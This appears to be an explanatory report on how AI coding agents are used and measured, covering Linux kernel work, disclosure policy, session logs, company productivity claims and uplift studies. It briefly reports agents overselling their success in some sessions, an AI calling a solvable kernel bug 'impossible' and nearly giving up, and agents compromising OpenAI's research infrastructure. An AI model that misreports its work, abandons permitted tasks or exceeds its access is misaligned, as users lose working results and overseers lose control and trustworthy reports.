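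The table shows the share of steps with each kind of comment and the average change in patch length when reviewers had made such a comment.

| Subject of the comment | Share of steps | Average change in lines |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 42.1% | 28.6 |
| Commit message | 40.2% | 26.0 |
| Interface design | 36.7% | 38.2 |
| Race conditions | 28.9% | 48.1 |
| Incomplete fix | 26.6% | 46.3 |
| Error handling | 21.8% | 46.6 |
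| Performance | 12.9% | 52.8 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one version can receive several kinds of comment. For the same reason, a performance comment did not necessarily cause the 53-line change that followed it. The categories are rough because Bai and Zhang sorted the comments by keyword. Still, comments on the commit message, which explains a change to later developers, were almost as common as comments on correctness, and a crash test does not check the message.

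Review can also make a patch much smaller. The first patch for one warning in the code for HFS+, an Apple file system, had 76 lines in three files. The second version changed one line. After five versions, 32 review messages and 1,166 days, the developers settled on two lines that set values the old code had left unset. Those lines take seconds to write, but someone had to understand how the file system allocates its storage to know they were right.

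In another case, syzbot reported a locking problem in general networking code, but the fault was in the code for L2TP, a tunnelling protocol. That code made a new tunnel visible to the rest of the kernel before finishing its setup. The accepted patch takes two locks, completes the setup and only then makes the tunnel visible.

An agent can use some of the knowledge from past bugs and their reviews. Bai and Zhang gave a coding agent running on Claude the crash report and a candidate patch for each of six recent bugs, and it produced a correct fix for one. When it also received similar past bugs and the lessons from their reviews, it fixed four, and with a diagnosis from a small model trained on revision histories it fixed five. With a second small model trained in the same way, it fixed only three, so the method is not yet dependable. Six bugs is also a very small sample for judging the method.

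### Torvalds's one-line fix

Torvalds now mostly reviews and merges other people's work, but in August 2026 he wrote a fix himself with an AI's help. According to Prakash, the bug was in Intel's Xe graphics driver and made the login screen restart endlessly on computers with certain graphics cards. The cause was one line that rounded a number up instead of down.

Finding the line took 18 boots and 24 debug patches, which are temporary changes that show what the kernel is doing. The AI added the debugging code, analysed the results and wrote the commit message. Torvalds directed the search and decided how long to continue. Several times the AI called the problem "impossible and unsolvable", and each time he refused to accept this. Prakash's account does not make clear which of them spotted the wrong function.

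Working alone, the AI would probably have stopped too early, and a benchmark would have counted the attempt as a failure. A harness can provide some of the persistence needed, as Carlini's did by restarting each agent as soon as it stopped. But Torvalds could also judge whether the AI's reasoning made sense, which a simple restart loop cannot do. Prakash thinks he would have found the bug without AI, but more slowly. Nobody ran that comparison, so the time saved is unknown.

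### Eight patches for faster file reads

Torvalds gave an AI a larger share of the work in October. He published eight patches that change how the kernel reads files from the page cache, which keeps recently used data in memory. In *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI*, Rudra (2026) explains the problem they address, which the developer Matthew Wilcox had raised in 2024 after seeing it in a customer's workload. Each read increases a counter to keep the data in memory and decreases it afterwards. When many threads read the same file, they slow each other down because they all have to update the same counter.

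The patches let a read skip the counter. To make this safe, the kernel waits briefly before reusing memory that has left the cache, so that a reader can finish copying. The drawback is that more memory sits idle in the meantime.

Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Experiments with AI-Generated Kernel Code, Sees 3x Speedup* (2026) gives the measurements from the commit message, in millions of reads per second:

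| Threads | Before | After | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 8 | Nearly 9 | About 1.1 |
| 4, on separate cores | 9–12 | 25–26 | 2.1–2.9 |
| 8 | About 10 | 30–33 | 3.0–3.3 |

The threefold speedup applies to eight threads that repeatedly read 16 bytes from one cached file. Torvalds measured it on his own four-core laptop with some of the kernel's security protections switched off. A single thread sped up by only about a tenth. Programs that read large blocks would probably gain less than the eight-thread test suggests, because they spend more time copying data and less on the counter. Some reads become slower, especially when the data is not yet in memory.

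In the commit message, Torvalds credits Claude Code with the code, the test programs, the review that produced a list of known problems and the first draft of the message, all "under my direction". He ran the measurements himself. The work was divided similarly in Carlini's compiler project, where the AI also wrote nearly everything and a person decided what to build and how to judge it. Torvalds apparently spends much of his effort on checking. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post critical of the project's use of AI, quotes a report that he ends every session with a cleanup pass of a couple of hours, in which the AI checks, for example, whether the comments match the code.

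The series is an experiment. Torvalds put it in a separate branch with no target release and listed unresolved questions about memory allocation, compatibility and possible slowdowns. He is also far from a typical user of AI tools. Someone who knows the kernel less well might get equally fast code from the same tool without recognising the problems he listed.

### The rules on declaring AI use

In April 2026, Linux 7.0 came with the project's first written policy on AI assistance. Levin, a kernel maintainer, drafted it after the project's leading developers agreed on the main points at their 2025 summit. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) summarises those points: a person must answer for each patch, purely machine-generated submissions are unwelcome, and developers should disclose the tools they use. An AI agent may not add a "Signed-off-by"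 line, and developers are to disclose its help in a separate line beginning "Assisted-by".

Brauner's July patch shortened this line to "Assisted-by: LLM" because Brauner thought that naming the model gave software companies free advertising and reviewers little information. But the shorter line gave reviewers even less. Hildenbrand (2026), who works on memory management, wrote in the thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* that the tag didn't show how a developer had used AI, and that a patch without the tag might still have involved AI. Another developer asked in the same thread which levels of help required the tag, with examples including a patch generated from a single prompt and one that its developer had carefully reviewed. A maintainer has reason to treat these two patches very differently, but both would carry the same line.

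The rule was also impossible to enforce. One participant in the discussion of Brauner's patch pointed out that a developer can deny having used AI, and that this had probably already happened with memory-management patches. Brauner suggested dropping the general rule and letting each part of the kernel decide what to ask for.

In October 2026, maintainers at that year's summit agreed to remove the tag requirement. According to the report that LPAR quotes, maintainers still want to know how a patch was made, but this information no longer has to go into the permanent description of the change. The suggestion was to put it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. Reviewers read the cover letter, but the code's history usually doesn't preserve it.

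Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still described the change as a proposal on 16 October. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, considered its adoption certain because key maintainers had already made the decision. Under the change, the person who signs off on a patch still answers for it, whatever tools they used. In July, a separate kernel document on generated content also contained a request for contributors to disclose their use of code-generation tools.

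Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, opposed the removal, arguing that the community should state its expectations even if some people will break them (OpenNET, 2026). Torvalds replied that forbidding AI for certain tasks was like telling developers not to use compilers. He expects developers to understand what they submit and doesn't want the rules to single out one tool. He had taken the same position in November 2025, when he called AI "just another tool" (Brown, 2027).

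LPAR objects that without the tag, nobody will be able to tell whether AI wrote the code behind a later defect. This is a loss even though the tag was unreliable, because an incomplete set of labelled patches would still have let researchers compare at least some AI-assisted changes with other changes, for instance by how often developers had to fix them.

### AI reviewers

The project also uses AI to review patches. A bot called Sashiko comments on submissions, and Torvalds defended it on the mailing list in July. In August, the networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski announced funding to use Meta's AI models for reviewing patches and writing and editing commit messages. According to Posch, several leading models review each patch so that maintainers can filter out false faults reported by only one of them. This filtering works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

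An AI review can save a maintainer time by catching an unchecked error or a mismatch between the code and its description before a person reads the patch. It may help less with objections like those in the L2TP case, which depend on how one part of the kernel relies on another. In tests on 100 other cases, Bai and Zhang found that access to past reviews improved a model's predictions of what human reviewers would object to, but only from a score of 0.27 to 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match. This was a single experiment, and it does not measure how good Sashiko is. AI comments also create work, because the developer has to answer them or explain why they are wrong.

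### Fixes and bug reports in November 2026

The merge window for Linux 7.4 was the busiest on record, with 19,671 changes since version 7.3, according to Phoronix figures in Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). Rudra (2026) reports in *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge* that Torvalds thinks AI might not be the only reason for the record number of changes. Many people expect 7.4 to become a long-term release, which maintainers support for years, so developers have a reason to get their work into it.

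In *Linux 7.4-rc2*, Torvalds (2026) announced an unusually large second release candidate on 8 November. Much of its bulk came from simple edits made by Coccinelle, a tool that applies the same change across many files and does not rely on AI. He wrote of the rest that "much of this was driven by various AI fixes". Alexei Starovoitov is a maintainer of BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small user-supplied programs after checking that they are safe. Torvalds wrote that, according to Starovoitov, BPF fixes were now arriving faster than new bug reports. He said this "sounds lovely if true" and that most other areas had probably not reached that point.

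Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that BPF saw more AI-written fixes than bug reports. But Torvalds was passing on a colleague's claim, which compared all BPF fixes, not just AI-written ones, with new bug reports. The headline also replaces his "much" with "most". As Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) notes, he did not identify which patches came from AI.

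The phrase "AI fixes" could mean patches that an AI wrote or patches that people wrote for bugs an AI had found. In August, Torvalds attributed many of the fixes in another large release candidate to reviews by AI tools. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* describes a process in which the tools report bugs and people then write the fixes. Torvalds's own Xe patch from the same month falls somewhere between these two kinds of patch.

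If Starovoitov is right, the backlog of BPF bugs is shrinking. If 300 reports were open and developers resolved 60 each week while 50 new ones arrived, they would clear the backlog in 30 weeks. Counting patches instead of resolved reports would be misleading. Of the 40 patches in 7.4-rc2 with Starovoitov's name on them, 12 only add or change tests.

### The load on reviewers

Finding and fixing more bugs should make Linux safer, but each report and patch takes up a maintainer's time. In May 2026 the project's private security list was filling up with duplicates, because different people were running similar AI tools on the same code and could not see each other's reports. GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026) quotes Torvalds asking people who find a bug with AI to write a patch as well.

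Patches then became a burden too. In November, Lorenzo Stoakes, a long-time reviewer of memory-management code, stopped offering general reviews. He gave the number of AI-generated patch series as the reason in his announcement, which is reproduced in TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down*. He will still review the areas he maintains. The announcement mentions only the volume of patches, but Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* also quotes a complaint about time wasted on "AI slop", or low-quality AI output.

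The two reports from November are compatible, because the BPF subsystem may have enough people to keep up with AI-generated reports while memory management may not. Good patches also need review. OpenAI's November run on Linux produced 948 patches. If a maintainer needed half an hour for each, reading them once would take 474 hours, or almost 12 working weeks. Rudra reports that Torvalds said in Prague in October that AI was improving the code but that the load on maintainers had become a real problem.

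### Patches nobody has counted

The kernel's public history cannot show how many patches an AI made without human help. Each change carries the name of a person, who may have spent a week on it or accepted an agent's first draft. The "Assisted-by" tag did not distinguish between these cases, and many developers may have left it out. TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* raises the same problem about a release candidate with 615 changes from 292 contributors.

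The number of AI-written patches that maintainers rejected is also unknown, because the official history contains only accepted changes. A release with 1,000 AI-written patches would look the same whether maintainers had accepted 80% of 1,250 submissions or 10% of 10,000. In the second case, they would have spent most of their reviewing time on patches they rejected.

The mailing-list archives contain rejected patches, and Bai and Zhang developed a way to link emails with merged code. But their dataset starts from bugs that developers eventually fixed, so the data leave out attempts that never led to a fix. Counting rejected AI patches would require developers to say truthfully in their cover letters how they made each one.

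## Records of how coding agents are used

Session logs show how a person and an AI divided the work on a change, which the Linux kernel's public history doesn't. The logs contain each message a developer typed, each command the agent ran and each line it wrote, so researchers can see who noticed a mistake and who corrected it. Code repositories show which of an agent's changes a project accepted, and AI companies publish figures on how their own staff use agents.

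Companies often quote the share of their code that an AI wrote, but this doesn't measure how much of the work the AI did alone. For example, a developer fixing the truncated archives in the backup program might send the agent 40 messages, name the faulty function and reject three designs, while the agent types every line. The AI's share of the code would be 100%. If the agent instead reproduced the bug unaided and traced it to a missing lock, and the developer typed the one-line fix, the AI's share would be zero, although it did most of the work.

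### Sessions on public projects

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects logs from developers who installed a tool that saves each agent session next to the code and records whether a person or an agent wrote each line. The data was first released in April 2026, and by September it covered almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 prompts from more than 700 public repositories. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. The developers are early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions, so the results may not hold for other users or for private company code.

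In 41% of sessions, agents wrote more than 99% of the code that developers then committed, or saved to the project's history. Baumann and colleagues call this vibe coding. It rose from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months. In another 25% of sessions, people wrote all the committed code themselves and used the agent for other jobs, such as explaining existing code. Explaining code was also the most common specific request overall, at 18% of prompts, compared with 12% for writing new code.

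Users kept steering even when the agent wrote everything. In the Claude Code sessions, they interrupted the agent or objected to its work in half of all turns (a turn is one prompt and the agent's response). Objections were about as common in vibe coding as in other sessions. Sessions averaged about 13 prompts, so a session would typically have six interruptions or objections. Some short sessions may have needed no correction, but their number can't be determined from the 41% figure.

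Agents rarely asked for help. Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in about 3% of turns. Wang, Yang and colleagues want agents to pause at decisions that shape the rest of the work, but judging by these logs, such pauses are uncommon in practice. The low rate is a problem because users objected far too often for agents to have usually guessed correctly what they wanted. Agents also sometimes oversold their success, in 1.8% of sessions according to an analysis by the research group Transluce that Baumann and colleagues cite.

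Most sessions still went fairly well. An AI judge rated each one from 0 to 100. The average score was 73, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. If the logs had missed another 10% of sessions because users gave up, counting those as zero would lower the average to 66.

The table compares the sessions by who wrote the committed code.

| | People only | People and agent | Agent (vibe coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
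| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Agent's lines that reached a commit | – | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Median model cost per 100 committed lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |
| Median session time per 100 committed lines | 7.6 min | 5.5 min | 10.7 min |
| Security findings per 1,000 added lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Across all sessions in which agents contributed code, 59% of the lines they wrote reached a commit. People left out about 30%, and agents overwrote about 8%, usually after a user asked for a different version. Some of the discarded code was probably useful, for instance as a quick experiment. The higher rate for vibe coding could mean that users received better code or that they checked it less carefully.

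Baumann and colleagues take the costs as a sign that the push for full autonomy may be counterproductive. However, the comparison is biased towards shared work, because the committed lines include lines that people typed, which used no tokens. The session times also leave out coding that people did before or after the session.

The security findings come from Semgrep, a program that searches code for risky patterns. A finding isn't necessarily a flaw that an attacker could use. Vibe-coded commits introduced about one finding in every 2,100 lines, nearly four times the rate for code that people wrote alone. The rate for all commits is surprisingly low, at 0.13 per 1,000 lines, or about one in every 7,700. If that figure covers the same commits, vibe coding produced less than 6% of the added lines despite its 41% share of sessions, so the other commits must be much larger. Some may contain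 copied libraries or generated files, which could lower their rate for reasons unrelated to who wrote the code.

Users also choose which tasks to delegate, which makes success rates in logs hard to compare over time. Suppose an agent completes 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and its users give it four easy tasks for every hard one. It completes 70% overall. A better model then raises the rates to 90% and 50%, and the users, now more confident, give it hard tasks 60% of the time. The overall rate falls to 66%, although the agent has improved at both kinds of task.

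### Pull requests by agents

Repositories record a later step, when a project decides whether to accept the work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 220,612 closed pull requests from 489 popular Python projects. Five agents produced 9,428 of those pull requests. The data end in November 2025, so they describe agents more than a year old.

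| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Share merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6,057 | 5,451 | 90% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 166 | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 874 | 69% |
| Cursor | 541 | 291 | 54% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 512 | 38% |

Projects merged 77% of the agents' pull requests, but Codex opened nearly two thirds of them. Without Codex, the merge rate is 55%. The differences in merge rate between agents may have little to do with code quality. If the users of one agent discard its bad attempts before opening a pull request, while another agent opens one at the start of every task, the first will have a higher merge rate even if their code is equally good. Different projects also use different agents.

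Developers mostly gave agents repetitive, well-structured work. Projects generally accepted narrow, clearly defined changes more often than changes that required a broad understanding of the code. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided the time between each project's first and latest agent pull request into four equal periods. Acceptance rates stayed fairly stable across these periods, but the gap between narrow and broad tasks shrank in the last one.

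They then compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people. The two groups differed in several ways, including the size of the changes and how people reviewed and merged them, but most differences were small. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as the human changes or less often, and most of these differences were not statistically significant.

This result is encouraging, but it covers only the code that projects accepted, after reviewers had filtered out the weaker work. It leaves out the 2,135 agent pull requests that projects rejected and the time reviewers spent on them. The human group may also include AI-written code. For example, the researchers identified Claude Code's work by a line in the description crediting Claude, which a developer can delete.

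In METR's maintainer study, reviewers would have accepted only about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, well below a 77% acceptance rate for all submissions. The agents in that study had one attempt at tasks the researchers had chosen, whereas users here picked the tasks and could ask for revisions before and after submission. Merged pull requests therefore include work that agents completed with people's help, and only some show an agent completing a task on its own.

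### What AI companies count

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. According to The Decoder, a similar figure the company gave earlier was an estimate by its leadership that included scripts and experimental code. Such code is often easy to write and short-lived, so including it could raise Claude's share without any change in who writes the main product.

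The amount of code has grown even faster than the AI's share of it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" and explained that engineers now direct and review much of the work instead of typing it. By the third quarter, according to the October filing, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Employees estimated a smaller benefit. In a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median respondent thought that Claude Mythos Preview multiplied their output by four, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought the true figure was a little lower.

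Another of Anthropic's estimates comes closer to measuring who directs the work. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. People still supervised the work, so the 26% doesn't mean that Claude completed a quarter of it alone. It is compatible with the 90% figure, because an engineer can decide what to build, choose the approach and judge the result while Claude writes all the code.

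OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, also reports 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work in the company's research organisation. This ratio only measures activity, because an agent's day can contain much more or much less useful work than a person's. Spending is also a measure of activity. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September, though a switch to more expensive models could account for part of the increase.

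Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's November charts show roughly eight times as much code per contributor, while the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. Researchers may be running larger or better experiments instead of more of them. They also need computing power, which agents cannot supply by writing code. OpenAI had also restricted its training systems since July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure.

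OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders can rarely check figures like these. One exception was from August to October 2026, when METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks. The METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up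 the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

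METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times its old rate without AI and at 2 times its old rate with it. That effect is large, but much smaller than the growth in code. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, but does not mention the restriction to well-specified tasks.

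The acceleration also does not show that AI worked alone. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. But researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that redactions had affected the report and publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could help other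 developers move faster.

METR found that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so access to the full evidence would not have settled everything. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR took no payment, but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

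In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it still disagreed publicly with the company about its early warning threshold, because METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

### Success on OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI published more direct evidence on autonomy in a September post. The company used an AI agent to review researchers' sessions with coding agents and judge whether the coding agent had succeeded and whether the researcher had stepped in. OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

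Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents still needed a lot of help. In the last six months of the data, researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Counting every success as autonomous would therefore have more than doubled the apparent rate of autonomous completion for tasks of this length.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed in November. EconoTimes gives its estimates of how often agents succeeded without human intervention:

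| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise can't be attributed to better models alone. The figures overstate the models' improvement if researchers learned to delegate tasks that suit agents, and understate it if they began to delegate harder tasks of the same length.

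Success rates varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. An agent watching a training run can compare the run's measurements with expected values, while serving code has to be fast and fit into a large existing system. The tasks may also differ in length, which would explain some of the gap.

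Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes agents as failing 75% of complex inference coding tasks, but that 75% includes tasks that an agent and a researcher finished together. The September results suggest there could be many such tasks. An engineer who wants working code may be satisfied with an agent that needs one correction.

### Naam's comparison with METR's horizons

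Naam calculates that at 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The internal data come from OpenAI's November post and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

The longer figures are METR horizons estimated from the models' ECI scores, not measured by METR. "Model-matched" means that both sides of the comparison refer to the same model. Naam also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. If the smaller ratios use the same internal figures, the matched estimates for OpenAI's and Google's own models are between six and seven hours, about a quarter of the 26.7-hour estimate.

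OpenAI's published success rates make the 12-minute figure plausible. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the middle of the two October bands, reaches 50% success at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. However, the 16-minute estimate is extrapolated from two bands that cover tasks of two to eight hours, so a small change in either band's success rate would move it considerably.

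The quantities also differ in what they count:

| | METR's time horizon | OpenAI's internal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Self-contained, with written instructions | Whatever researchers chose to delegate |
| Human time | Mostly timed, with people new to the project | Estimated |
| Success | Mostly a program's score | An AI classifier's judgment of the session |
| Human help | Impossible during a run | Possible, and counts against the agent |

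The last difference matters because a researcher may step in when the agent doesn't need help. If the researcher changes their mind about a chart's format halfway through, the agent has not completed the task unaided, even if its work was good. Other requests may be impossible, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum.

Such cases greatly shorten an 80% horizon. The agent in the discussion of METR's method, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a β of 0.6, had an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours. If 15% of tasks of every length ended in failure or intervention for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability, it would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to succeed on 80% of all tasks. It could do that only on tasks of up to 39 minutes. If more than 20% of tasks ended this way, the agent would have no 80% horizon, even if it never made a mistake.

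The estimates of human time could add to the gap, because OpenAI's may be for a researcher who already knows the code, while METR times newcomers. If newcomers need three times as long, the same work counts as a three-hour task for METR and a one-hour task for OpenAI. Together with the 15% of unavoidable failures, this would account for a factor of about 15, reducing Naam's 33-fold gap to roughly twofold. The threefold difference and the 15% are both invented figures, but neither is extreme.

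Two other differences would have the opposite effect, making the internal horizon too long and the true gap larger than 33. Researchers probably avoid delegating tasks they expect an agent to fail, and OpenAI's September figures excluded uncertain outcomes, which may be more common in messy work.

A gap also remains at 50% success, where unavoidable failures matter less. The internal horizon is about 2.2 hours, roughly one eighteenth of the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra. Naam is therefore probably right that agents working unaided complete much shorter tasks in real research than on METR's benchmark.

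Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The choice of 80% matters here too. Curves drawn through OpenAI's March and October figures give these horizons:

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

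The internal horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, compared with the 3.6 months reported for METR's newest tasks and seven months in its original trend. The 80% horizon hardly grew because the agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the fitted curve. This is a known weakness of 80% horizons. Neither growth rate is reliable, because there were only two bands per month and the assignments changed over time.

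A fairer test would give engineers and agents the same tasks. OpenAI could take a random sample of its researchers' requests, time outside engineers as they complete them, and run the agents on them again without letting anyone interrupt. Graders would then decide which results the researchers could have used.

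## Experiments and arguments on keeping people involved

An experiment on whether engineers and agents do better together needs to give the same tasks to engineers alone, agents alone, and engineers working with agents. Without the third group, it would show only whether engineers or agents do better alone. A team needs to know whether the combination does better before it decides how closely to supervise an agent.

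### What a full comparison requires

Researchers would draw tasks at random from a real backlog, without first checking which ones suit AI. Each task would go to an engineer working alone, an AI system working alone, and a different engineer working with AI. All three would get the same budget, for example $400 per task. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, that pays for four hours of the first engineer's work, $400 of model use for the AI working alone, or two hours of the second engineer's work and $200 of model use. Maintainers who don't know where a result came from would then decide whether to accept it.

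The budget matters because an engineer with four hours and an agent has more resources than an engineer with only the four hours. Without an agents-alone condition, an experiment can't show how much the engineers added. If people complete 40% of the tasks alone and 62% with an agent, the agent has clearly helped. But if the agent would have completed 60% by itself, the engineers' time added only two percentage points.

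Real studies fall short of this design. METR's trials with open-source developers did not test agents working alone. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) compared people using agents with people using copilots, which suggest code but leave more of the work to the programmer. It tested neither people nor agents alone. Participants got 60% of tasks right with agents and 25% with copilots, but the sample was small. If the two figures are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 6 to 64 percentage points. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) has all three conditions for a range of professional tasks and balances the order in which graders see the results. But different experts worked with and without AI, so a difference in their skill could look like an effect of the AI.

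### METR's trials with and without AI

In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. From February to June that year, 16 open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, which usually meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

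The tools were far weaker than current ones. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) also points out that the developers used the agent interactively rather than leaving it to work alone. The trial is therefore evidence about early AI assistance, not autonomous completion.

Even for its own time, the result is less certain than the headline figure suggests. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalysed METR's public data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how the tasks were averaged. AI may have helped on anywhere between 3% and 82% of the tasks, because developers did each task only once, either with or without AI, and nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Another reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumed that results vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. Under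 that assumption, repeated trials could find that tasks take anywhere from 55% less time with AI to 193% more.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals included zero.

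METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

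For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. AI cuts four of them to one hour each and doesn't speed up the other six, so the total falls from 40 hours to 28, a saving of 30%. If the developer submits only the other six, the trial will show no saving.

Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers worked on other things while an agent was running. Developers left some tasks in the no-AI condition unfinished, and one developer completed no tasks in that condition. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but how much larger can't be determined from the data.

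Asking developers directly avoids the refusals but depends on their judgment, which was badly wrong in the first trial. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents put the increase in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's trial from that period had found a slowdown. The trial had different participants and measured speed rather than value, but the contrast is a reason to treat the newer figures with caution.

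### Comparing two models on a fixed task

If people refuse to work without AI, an experiment can give everyone an AI and vary which one they get. METR's research note *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this design, in which participants were randomly assigned to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. They all had the same task, to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing AI model further) run faster, and each had eight hours of active working time.

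Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result the other group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Because everyone had the same task, participants could not withhold the work that suited AI best.

The 1.8 measures how much sooner the Fable group reached one particular result, not how much better its final result was. For example, if the script originally took 100 minutes to run, the Opus group might cut this to 40 minutes in eight hours. The Fable group might reach 40 minutes in 4.4 hours but, with the easy improvements used up, get only to 36 minutes by the end. The speedup would still be 1.8 times, although the final scripts' running times would differ by just 10%.

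The clock also counted only the time people spent actively working. A model that can work longer between instructions therefore scores better even if the whole job takes just as long. That helps someone who has other work to do, but not someone who is waiting for the script.

Comparing the two groups shows the gain from a newer model, not the gain from having AI at all. It also can't show how much the people contributed, which would require running the same models without anyone steering them. The task suits agents unusually well, because a program can measure the running time after every change. The gain could be much smaller on work where people have to judge the result.

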